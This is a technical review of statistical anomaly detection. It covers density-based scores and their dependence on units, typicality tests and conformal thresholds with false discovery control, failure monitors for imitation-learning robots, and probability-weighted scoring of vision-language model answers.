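Engineers can record vibration power in raw units or in decibels, which are logarithmic. In raw units the density is e^(−x), which is 0.905 at x = 0.1 and 0.050 at x = 3, so 3 is the more anomalous reading. Decibels differ from ln x only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the order. The density of ln x is xe^(−x), which is 0.090 at x = 0.1 and 0.149 at x = 3. On this scale 0.1 is the more anomalous reading, although the machine and the measurements are the same. Taking logarithms spreads out the small readings, which lowers the density around them.

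The choice of units also changes which readings are flagged. The smallest region containing 95% of healthy readings runs from 0 to 3.0 if the engineer measures its length in raw units. If she measures its length in decibels, the region runs from 0.042 to 4.77 in raw units. A detector that flags readings outside the first region flags a reading of 4 but not 0.02, while one that uses the second region flags 0.02 but not 4. Both detectors flag 5% of healthy readings, so their false-alarm rates give no reason to choose between them.

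Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem is general. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector should classify an observation the same way under any two descriptions that an invertible function can convert into each other. Density violates this principle. Converting x into new variables, as in a normalizing flow, divides its density by the factor by which the conversion stretches the space around x. If p is the original density, stretching one variable by p(x)/s(x) therefore gives every point x a density of s(x), for any continuous function s that stays above some positive number. A simple case is to replace each vibration reading with the share of healthy readings below it. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so every reading has density 1 and none is more anomalous than another by density.

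Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with two or more variables, an invertible function can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Even a normalizing flow that turned nominal data into perfect Gaussian noise could therefore still map anomalies near the centre.

These functions are adversarial, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely distort their data to mislead a detector. They worry more about transformations that nobody chose with anomalies in mind, such as a camera's colour response. In their example, most pixels of an image are nearly black and a few are white, which a viewer would pick out as odd. But the white pixels fill a cube of colour space only a thousandth as large as the cube of near-black shades, so both have a density of about 0.001. A perfect density model would flag neither group, but would flag one particular dark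 grey, whose density is 0.0001.

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the choice of variables. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if the anomalies are spread uniformly over the space. But faults spread uniformly over vibration powers from 0.01 to 10 would fall below 1 about a tenth of the time, while faults spread uniformly over the same range in decibels would do so two-thirds of the time. Choosing the variables therefore amounts to guessing how faults are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the guess explicit by dividing the nominal density by the density of a background distribution that describes the anomalies. A change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

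It can help to know only the direction in which faults push a reading. If only strong vibration is dangerous, an engineer can rank readings by the share of healthy readings above them. This share is the same in raw units and in decibels (5% at x = 3). *Monotonic anomaly detection* (Lenz and van Leeuwen, 2024) builds such knowledge into distance-based detectors. For a variable in which only high values signal strain, it replaces the absolute difference |y − x| between a new value y and a training value x with max(0, y − x), so that low values add nothing to the score. On 10,000 simulated machine records with 339 failures, this change raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.823 to 0.922. On records of 520 people with symptoms of diabetes, 320 of whom had the disease, it lowered the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.923, so assuming a direction can also make detection worse.

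### High densities for foreign images

A well-known failure of image models set off much of this debate. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, and a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

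A year later, the same group offered an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), arguing that a detector should look for typical densities instead of high ones. With d independent standard Gaussian variables, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away because so little volume is close to the centre. This also happens with far fewer variables than an image has. If a turbine's 24 parameters were independent and Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a healthy row would average 24 and would fall below 5 only about once in 80,000 rows. If a broken data logger recorded every sensor's average value, its rows would have a distance of 0, the least suspicious score possible.

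The typicality test scores an observation by |−log p(x) − H|, where H is the average of −log p over the training data, so it can flag a density for being too high as well as too low. For a batch, it replaces −log p(x) with the batch average. With the CIFAR-10 flow and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. The test fails when a model gives nominal and foreign images the same spread of densities. One model trained on clothing did so for pictures of letters, and the test flagged about 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images in each. Le Lan and Dinh point out that typicality also depends on the choice of variables, because every observation is perfectly typical after a change to uniform variables.

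*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports success with a related test and concludes that the earlier failures do not prove the models wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models. They argue that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would never produce a house number, so the true density there is zero, and no change of variables can raise it above a positive density.

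A small error would be enough to make a density model assign foreign images a higher probability than nominal ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely nominal images and 10,000 foreign ones. If the model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images, each of them gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million left for each nominal image. The mistake would be hard to notice, because the average log-likelihood of nominal data, the standard check on a density model, would fall by only 0.01.

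Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. In sensor data, I expect healthy and faulty readings to usually overlap, because measurement noise spreads healthy readings over a continuous range and an early fault can easily produce readings inside it.

Overlap also limits what any score can achieve. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that every score, even one computed from the true nominal density, does no better than chance against some anomalies. In their example, the nominal data come from two independent Gaussian sensors. The anomaly flips the sign of the second reading whenever it differs from the first, so the sensors always deviate in the same direction. Each altered reading has the same density as the one it replaced, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the change from single observations.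 *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that most corrections to likelihood still reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every node of the model, but tests whole batches rather than single observations.

Inversions like the one with house numbers seem to be rare in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ranked observations by their likelihood under a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 detectors. They attribute the difference from images to tables having fewer variables, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. Two of their choices favour this result. They count an inversion only where most other detectors do clearly better,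 which excludes any dataset on which most detectors rank anomalies backwards. They also tuned every method on labelled anomalies, which would be impossible for a turbine that has never failed. Still, the evidence suggests that density in the variables people happen to record often gives a useful order, though no theorem guarantees it.

### Pham's theorem on tied scores

A good order is of limited use if the output discards part of it. Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, studies this loss in software systems made of many small services. When such a system fails, many services look abnormal at once, and the operator wants to know which one caused the failure. The deviation of a measurement x from its normal value c is |x − c|. Pham proves that if a score gives two different deviations the same value, there are two possible failures with identical scores but different causes, even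 though the cause has the largest deviation in each.

The proof compares two failures in which deviations of 4 and 40 both receive the score 1, as they would from a flag with a threshold of 3. In the first failure, service 1 is the cause and deviates by 40, while service 2 deviates by 4. In the second, the two services are swapped. The operator sees the scores (1, 1) both times, so he or she has to name the same service as the cause and is wrong once. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because any random rule is wrong at least half the time in one of the two failures.

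The theorem applies to quantiles estimated by counting as well as to flags, because counting gives the same score to all readings beyond the most extreme healthy one. Pham tested this on 735 failures that researchers had injected into three systems. Pham's method ranked the true cause first in 68% of cases, averaged over fault types, when deviations were measured in standard deviations, but in only 13% or 14% with rank-based versions of the scores.

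The theorem assumes that the cause deviates most, and Pham warns that this is often false. Suppose a service calls a backend 16 times in a row for each request, and a fault delays every call by three of the backend's standard deviations. The service's total delay is 16 times the delay of one call. If the calls vary independently, the service's standard deviation is √16 = 4 times the backend's, so the service deviates by 12 standard deviations and the backend by 3. Ranking by deviation would then put the service above the backend, even though the backend is the cause. In general, k such calls multiply the deviation by √k.

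The divisor can also make a score misleading. In one disk fault, an unrelated email service scored 4.6 × 10¹⁴ because its response time, normally almost constant, rose from 4.6 to 5.0 milliseconds. The faulty disk scored 5.1 × 10⁹. Both scores divide the deviation by the interquartile range of normal readings, which was close to zero for the email service. Pham's method combines scores for what other services can observe, such as response time, with scores for internal measurements, such as processor use. A person must label which measurements are internal, because nominal data do not contain that information.

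### When a flag is enough for a decision

The owner of a turbine usually wants to know whether to send someone to look at it. Suppose an inspection costs C and, if there is a fault, prevents a loss of L. The inspection pays for itself on average when

P(fault | x) > C/L.

If an inspection costs 2,000 dollars and an undetected fault costs 100,000, inspecting is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 2%. If that probability rises with the deviation score, this rule is the same as inspecting when S(x) > t for a single threshold t. An owner who has a flag set at that threshold could not improve the decision by also seeing the score.

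A detector needs more than two outputs if the owner has more than two possible actions. The owner might ignore a reading, inspect the turbine at the next planned stop, or shut it down at once, and choosing among these three requires two thresholds. With fixed costs, a label with three levels is enough, so this argument supports only one grade per action.

The case for keeping the full score is stronger when inspectors are scarce. In the earlier example with ten healthy observations and four faulty ones, a threshold of 1.7 flagged eight observations, four of them faulty. If each came from a different machine and a crew could visit only two, picking two of the eight at random would find one fault on average, while picking the two with the highest scores, 9.0 and 4.5, would find two. The cut-off for a visit then depends on how many machines look abnormal that day, so nobody can set it in advance.

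Costs can change too. If the cost of an inspection rose to 20,000 dollars, the limit would rise from 2% to 20%, and the old flags would not show which readings exceed it. Menon and Williamson formalize this point by training a detector to separate nominal data from a uniform background. What the ideal detector recovers depends on the ratio between the costs of its two kinds of error. With one cost ratio, it recovers a single density level set, which is a flag. With a mixture of all cost ratios, it recovers the whole density, and with a mixture of ratios only up to some maximum, it recovers the density below a matching cut-off. An owner who knows the range in which costs will vary therefore needs an accurate score only over the corresponding range.

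### What Bayes' rule requires beyond nominal data

These rules all use the probability of a fault, which Bayes' rule gives as

P(fault | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

Here p is the density of healthy readings, q is the density of readings from faulty machines, and π is the share of readings that come from faulty machines. Nominal data can determine p but contain no information about q or π.

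The example is a vibration reading of 10, which only one healthy reading in 22,000 would exceed. Healthy and faulty readings both follow exponential distributions. The table keeps the healthy distribution fixed and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of readings from faulty machines, π | Average faulty reading | Probability of a fault at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 4% |
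| 1% | 2 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.5 | Below 0.001% |

The owner would have the same nominal data, deviation score and density quantile in every row. In the last row, faults make the machine quieter, so the probability of a fault falls as the reading rises. Ranking by density in raw units therefore puts the readings in exactly the wrong order.

Nominal data also don't include the costs of faults. Suppose one reading means a 90% probability of a dead thermometer, which would cost 500 dollars to ignore, and another means a 5% probability of a loose vane that would destroy a compressor worth a million dollars. The expected losses are 450 and 50,000 dollars, so the second reading deserves attention first even if the first has a far higher deviation score. Researchers can find out whether deviation scores follow severity only by testing them on faults of known severity.

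## Statistical guarantees for flags

Nominal data cannot show how likely a fault is, but they are enough to limit how often a healthy machine sets off an alarm. This is the strongest argument for flags. A turbine's owner has to decide whether to send a crew, and a known false-alarm rate lets them work out in advance how much they would spend on wasted trips if they sent one after every alarm. At one false alarm per 1,000 healthy readings, an owner who checks 2,000 healthy readings a month would send the crew on about two wasted trips a month.

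The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored readings at random would also satisfy it, so a low false-alarm rate is not evidence that the flag detects faults.

### Three ways to set a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed quantile. An engineer who wants a 5% false-alarm rate takes the 95th percentile of the scores in a calibration set of nominal data held out of training. This works well with thousands of scores. With 20, the 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, so 5% of the calibration scores lie above it. But a new nominal score is equally likely to land in any of the 21 gaps around those 20 scores, and two of the gaps lie above the 19th. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/21 on average, or about 9.5%.

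A conformal threshold corrects this by counting the new observation as a member of the group. For n calibration scores and a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 20 scores and α = 5%, the position is 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the largest calibration score and the false-alarm rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. With fewer than 19 scores, the position exceeds n, so no calibration score is high enough to guarantee 5%.

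The conformal threshold requires only that the calibration scores and the new healthy score be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable. Scores from consecutive rows of a turbine's log generally aren't, because each row resembles the one before it and conditions change with the seasons.

An extreme-value fit is for false-alarm rates too low to estimate by counting. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a score exceeds a high level u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, so that

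P(S > u + y) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The engineer estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the calibration scores above u. At ξ = 0 the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ), and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 healthy vibration readings exceed 3.0, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0. A reading of 10 is then a one-in-22,000 event. If ξ is really 0.2, it is a one-in-1,600 event. Fifty readings are too few to distinguish these two values of ξ, since its standard error is about 0.14. Unlike the other two methods, the fit still gives graded scores beyond the largest calibration score, but we can barely check them against the data there, as with the Gaussian tail earlier.

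### Why conformal p-values are valid

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the conformal comparison as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

Flagging every observation with p ≤ α limits the false-alarm rate to α. In the earlier example with ten nominal scores, the faults that scored 1.8 and 3.0 get p-values of 5/11 and 2/11. The faults that scored 4.5 and 9.0 both get 1/11.

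To prove the guarantee, suppose the new observation is healthy and no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the rank of its score among all n + 1 scores, counted from the largest down, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. The p-value is that rank divided by n + 1, so the probability that p is at most k/(n + 1) is exactly k/(n + 1) for each of these whole numbers k. For an α between two such fractions, the probability equals the lower one, so it never exceeds α. Ties can only raise p, because the formula counts every tied calibration score.

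The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a neural network as well as a Mahalanobis distance. The rule also isn't overly conservative. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below α when there are no ties.

However, this probability is an average over all the calibration sets that an owner might have collected, and each owner has only one. Suppose the threshold is the largest of 19 scores. The false-alarm rate averages 5%, but for a particular owner it exceeds 10% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of healthy scores. This would happen to about 13.5% of owners (0.9¹⁹). Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. This stronger guarantee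 can reduce the number of detections.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A 5% false-alarm rate can still leave an operator with mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turbines have faults and the detector catches all 20. It also flags about 49 of the 980 healthy ones, so 71% of its flags are false. The false discovery rate is the average share of false flags among all flags, counted as zero when there are none. Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that keeps this rate below a target q for m tests:

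1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Report the k observations with the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 tests and q = 10%, an observation needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged alone. If the procedure flags 20 observations, the 20th-smallest p-value can be as high as 0.002. The limit rises because a longer list can contain more false flags at the same percentage.

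*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) gives an equivalent form of the procedure that makes it easier to see why it works. Let C be the number of calibration scores at or above a threshold t, and R the number of test scores at or above t. If all m tested machines were healthy, about m(1 + C)/(n + 1) of them would score at or above t. The procedure raises t from its lowest value until this estimate is at most qR.

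Now let V be the number of healthy machines among the R. At the stopping point, the share of false flags satisfies

V/R ≤ q · (n + 1)/m · V/(1 + C).

As t rises, the next healthy score that it passes is equally likely to be any of those left, whether from a tested machine or the calibration set. A short calculation then shows that the average of V/(1 + C) never exceeds its starting value, m₀/(n + 1), where m₀ is the number of healthy machines tested. Substituting this bound into the inequality gives a false discovery rate of at most qm₀/m, which is no more than q.

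This needed a separate argument because the usual proof assumes independent p-values, and conformal p-values share a calibration set. If that set contains unusually high scores, every p-value goes up. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two healthy observations is only 1/(n + 2), but even this can invalidate other methods. Fisher's combination test, for example, adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test for any anomaly in a batch. When there are three times as many test observations as calibration points, and both numbers are large, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

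Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate because the dependence among the p-values is positive. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the exact condition is that the probability that the p-values as a group are high must not fall as the p-value of one healthy observation rises. The result applies to scores from a separate calibration set. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) describes variants that save data by using the same records for training and calibration but lack a strict guarantee.

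### Ties beyond the calibration range

With 99 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. A score just above the largest calibration score gets this p-value, and so does a score a thousand times larger. Pham's theorem covers ties of this kind.

The ties can also stop the procedure from reporting anything. With 1,000 tests and a target of 10%, k observations at 0.01 qualify only if 0.01 ≤ k × 0.1/1,000, so k must be at least 100. If fewer reach that floor, the procedure can include them only in a list of more than 100 that extends to higher p-values. Suppose 50 turbines have faults and all score far above any healthy machine. On average, nine or ten healthy turbines will also reach the floor, bringing the total to about 60, so the operator will usually get an empty list.

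*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) derives a general limit on detection from this floor. In the example, any list contains at least 10% of the turbines but only 5% have faults, so at least half the flags in any list are false. The average share of false flags must stay below 9.5% (the 10% target times the 95% of turbines that are healthy). Lists can therefore appear at most 19% of the time, and the average detection rate cannot exceed 19% even if the score separates faulty from healthy machines perfectly. For the detection rate to approach 100% in a large fleet with the same share of faults, the owner needs at least 180 calibration scores, and possibly more.

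To report a single turbine out of 1,000 at the same target, the owner would need 9,999 calibration scores. More nominal data lower the smallest possible p-value, but it never reaches zero. The operator can still sort the reported turbines by their raw scores, but the false discovery guarantee covers only which turbines are on the list, not their order.

### Contaminated data, local validity and later choice of threshold

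All of this assumes a clean calibration set. Bashari and colleagues studied contaminated ones, with n₀ healthy and n₁ faulty records. They prove that the false-alarm rate at level α is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the faulty records that score at or below the threshold. If the faulty records tend to score higher than the healthy ones, F is less than 1 − α and false alarms become rarer than intended.

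Faulty records in the set can raise the threshold, which causes missed faults. Suppose the set has 950 healthy and 50 faulty records, every faulty record outscores every healthy one, and α is 2%. The threshold is then the 981st smallest score, which belongs to the 31st faulty record. The false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1%, but a new fault of the same kind is flagged only if it outscores at least 31 of the 50 old ones, which happens 39% of the time. In experiments on nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues consistently found false-alarm rates below the target. The rate can instead exceed the target if faults score low, as they would when a fault makes a machine quieter.

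Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove outliers also removes healthy records with high scores, which pushes the threshold too low and raises the false-alarm rate. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect a limited number of the highest-scoring records, for example 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this recovered detections while keeping false alarms under control. The method requires someone who can recognise a fault in an old record.

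False-alarm rates can also differ widely between operating conditions without this showing in the overall rate. If a turbine runs at full load 10% of the time and all its false alarms occur then, an overall rate of 5% means a rate of 50% at full load. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge each observation mainly against others recorded under similar conditions. In their bicycle-hire example, a count that is normal at 8:00 may be a novelty at another hour.

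Comparing each observation only with similar calibration records leaves fewer records to use, so Wu and colleagues also draw on the test data, weighted to account for the novelties in it. The resulting p-values lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires, so the researchers replace that procedure with a more elaborate selection step. Their proof requires the same mix of conditions in the calibration and test data. Testing summer data against a winter calibration set would violate this, although the method tolerated some shifts in practice.

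An operator must also fix the target before looking at the results. Someone who sees too few reports at 5% and switches to 10% loses the guarantee. Even with a fixed target, the share of false flags in a single list can be far above the average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by computing an upper limit on the share of false flags at every possible threshold. All the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the operator can compare them before choosing a threshold.

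They can do this because the ranks of healthy test scores among calibration scores follow a known joint distribution, which depends only on the number of each. A computer can simulate this distribution without any model of the machine. This restores some of the flexibility of a graded score, since users can choose a threshold that suits the size of the crew or the cost of an inspection, but it does not distinguish between scores beyond the calibration range.

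Lee and colleagues address the shortage of calibration data more directly by using every nominal record for both training and calibration. They replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for a healthy observation, and use a corresponding procedure that controls the false discovery rate even when the e-values depend on one another. Their method outperformed earlier ones when nominal data were scarce. In its simplest version, however, it gives every observation above the threshold the same e-value and all others zero, so these e-values are no more graded than binary flags.

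### Robots calibrated on successful runs

Researchers have tested such thresholds on real and simulated robot failures. In imitation learning, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations, and a monitor can then check its attempts for signs of failure, using successful runs as the nominal data. Consecutive camera images are too similar to be exchangeable, so researchers calibrate on whole runs, for example by keeping only the highest score from each. With a 5% limit, at most one in 20 new successful runs should then trigger any alarm.

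*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) introduces a monitor called FAIL-Detect. Its most consistent score uses a flow model, trained on successful demonstrations, that turns each observation into noise. The score is the squared distance of that noise from zero. The threshold varies during a run. At each moment, it is the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin wide enough to cover 95% of a second group of successful runs.

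They tested several scores on four simulated tasks and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill with two robot arms. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs left unflagged. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. If exactly 5% of successful runs had been flagged, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that only 57% of failures were flagged. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best score for a task requires having seen failures.

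The simulated tasks had hundreds of calibration runs, but some of the real ones had as few as 12 in the second group. Even a margin that covers all 12 can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1/13, or 7.7%. Xu and colleagues noticed that changing the target rate between 1% and 10% made little difference on the real robots, because with so few runs the threshold often stayed the same.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine two scores in a monitor called FIPER. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the other measures how widely its possible next actions are scattered. Each score is summed over a short time window, and the monitor raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. This can't produce a higher false-alarm rate than either score alone, so the conformal limit also applies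 to the combined alarm. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and ten for each of two real ones, and averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

The version Römer and colleagues recommend detected 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. The proof does not cover this version, because it computes a separate threshold for each moment and a long run gives the scores many chances to cross it. A conformal band, which the proof does cover, reduced false alarms to 16% but also reduced detections to 72%. It raised the alarm later, on average at 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%. Römer and colleagues prefer the earlier warnings for work such as surgical assistance. They also tried combining the two scores into a weighted sum, which performed no better than requiring both flags.

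Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the best results of the three studies in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their model is trained on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera will show a few frames later, given the recent images and the robot's commands. The score measures how far the actual image differs from the prediction. For each of four tasks, such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue, they calibrated on 19 successful runs with a 5% limit. The formula gives position 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest score in any of those runs.

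The monitor detected 306 of 320 failures and flagged 2 of 80 successful runs when the camera was on the robot's wrist. With a fixed camera, it detected fewer than half of the failures and flagged no successful runs.

| Monitor and threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Römer and colleagues, conformal band | 72% | 16% |
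| Römer and colleagues, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% |
| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |

The studies used different tasks, so the table doesn't show which monitor is better. Huang and colleagues' own comparisons are more informative about the guarantee. When they instead scored the same model's uncertainty about the next image, using the same 19 runs and wrist camera, the monitor raised no false alarms but detected only 4.1% of failures. Both scores stayed within the 5% limit, and the difference appeared only in the runs with failures.

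The headline result also depended somewhat on luck. When Huang and colleagues trained the model four times with different random seeds, the wrist camera's false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and its detection rate 93.4%. They had caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by moving an object or freezing the camera image. The monitor caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. Each of the four separate thresholds was the largest of 19 scores, so there is a 44% chance that at least one has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

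With only nineteen runs, p-values cannot grade the alarms, because every alarm has the same p-value of 0.05, whether the needle has slipped slightly or blood has covered the lens. The raw scores do differ, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether higher scores meant worse failures.

### When conditions drift

The guarantee fails when new healthy observations no longer resemble the calibration set. Suppose hot weather raises the average of the exponentially distributed vibration readings used earlier from 1 to 1.5. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate now flags 13.6% of healthy readings. A threshold set for 0.1% flags 1%, ten times as many as intended, so the relative increase here is larger for the stricter threshold.

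In Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run when conditions changed and the thresholds were still calibrated to the original ones. In one task, they gave the robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. In another, they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but required collecting those runs first. In simulation, where the change was a bumped camera, the original thresholds still worked well.

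Xu and colleagues add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. That is plausible, but it changes what the flag means, and a binary flag can't record that a run succeeded but was poorly executed.

Drift also helps explain why Römer and colleagues' conformal thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs when the targets were 10% or less. The proof covers only familiar conditions, but their tests included blocks of new sizes and ropes in new positions. They suspect that small calibration sets and the use of the same runs for training and calibration also contributed. On the real tasks, ten calibration runs could not have guaranteed any rate below 1/11 (9.1%), even without drift.

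If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration records that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports that weighting restored a 5% false-alarm rate for calibration sets of every size tested. Weighting also made the smallest possible p-value about 2.4 times as large, so more scores tied at that minimum. *Almost Controlled* (2026) shows that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can slightly exceed its target false discovery rate with weighted p-values. In one example with a 10% target, the rate is about 0.1 + 0.188/√n for n calibration records, or 11.9% with 100 records and 10.2% with 10,000.

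Weighting cannot help when the calibration set contains nothing like the new conditions. If the set contains only white and grey towels, no choice of weights can make it represent a green one. Similarly, a turbine owner whose calibration data end in spring may have no records that resemble the first hot week of summer.

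## Controlled comparisons of graded and binary outputs

To measure how much useful information a binary flag leaves out, an experiment must keep the detector the same and change only the form of its output. A false-alarm guarantee doesn't provide this measurement. Some researchers have run such experiments in software, ranking the same images first with a score and then with a coarser output. Others have given people graded or binary alarms and recorded how they responded.

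### One model output scored in two ways

The most tightly controlled comparison uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. When a user asks whether a photograph shows a defect, such a model computes a probability for every possible answer and then gives one of them, normally the most probable. Several recent detectors use that answer as their anomaly score. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, compared this decoded answer with an average over all the possible answers,

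S(x) = Σₐ v(a) p(a | x),

where p(a | x) is the probability of answer a for input x, and v(a) is the answer's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, S is the probability of "yes". Two images with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.94 both get the answer "yes", but S ranks the second above the first. Decoding a single answer can also lose this order on longer scales. For example, a model rating two images from 0 to 5 might give the rating 3 a probability of 60% for both. If the other 40% goes to 2 for one image and to 4 for the other, the decoded answer is 3 both times, but the probability-weighted averages are 2.6 and 3.4.

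For a yes-or-no question, the decoded answer is the flag S(x) > 0.5. The experiment therefore compares a score with a flag derived from it, using the same model, image and question.

Song and Lee tested four openly available models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V-4.5). They used seven answer scales, ranging from yes-or-no to a 91-value rating from 0.0 to 9.0 in steps of 0.1. Two of the four benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA, contain photographs of industrial products and materials. The other two, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, contain videos in which a detector must find the frames that show violence, accidents or crime. For XD-Violence, they used average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged frames that are anomalous, and average precision weights the precision at each threshold by the share of all anomalies first flagged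 at that threshold.

The probability-weighted score won all 112 comparisons.

| Benchmark | Measure | Decoded answer | Probability-weighted score | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | AUROC | 73.1 | 89.6 | 16.46 |
| VisA | AUROC | 63.1 | 83.1 | 19.95 |
| UCF-Crime | AUROC | 77.0 | 84.6 | 7.66 |
| XD-Violence | Average precision | 56.2 | 67.2 | 10.97 |

The result also held for models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, for reworded questions, and when Song and Lee asked whether the image was normal instead of anomalous. But some gains were small. On UCF-Crime, five of the 28 confidence intervals included zero, and the smallest gain was 0.99 points. Averaging the scores of neighbouring video segments, a common step in practice, reduced the mean gain to as little as 2.28 points on UCF-Crime and 3.01 on XD-Violence. This smoothing turns coarse answers into graded ones, since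 a segment rated "yes" between two rated "no" gets an intermediate score.

In *Probe-VAD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage with another model on three video benchmarks. They asked the model ten yes-or-no questions about whether the severity of a clip reaches 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and averaged the ten probabilities of "yes". This detected anomalies substantially better than asking the model to write down a number.

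### Tied answers and finer scales

The weighted score could outperform the decoded answer by separating inputs with the same answer or by reordering inputs with different answers. To find out which, Song and Lee ranked the inputs by decoded answer and used the weighted score only to break ties. Averaged over all seven scales, this recovered at least 95% of the weighted score's gain on every benchmark. Recovery is 100% by construction for the two scales with only two answers, but the average over the other five was also at least 90.7%. Recovery was lower for the finest scale on video, at 73% for UCF-Crime and 75% for XD-Violence, so there the weighted score also corrected the order of inputs with different answers.

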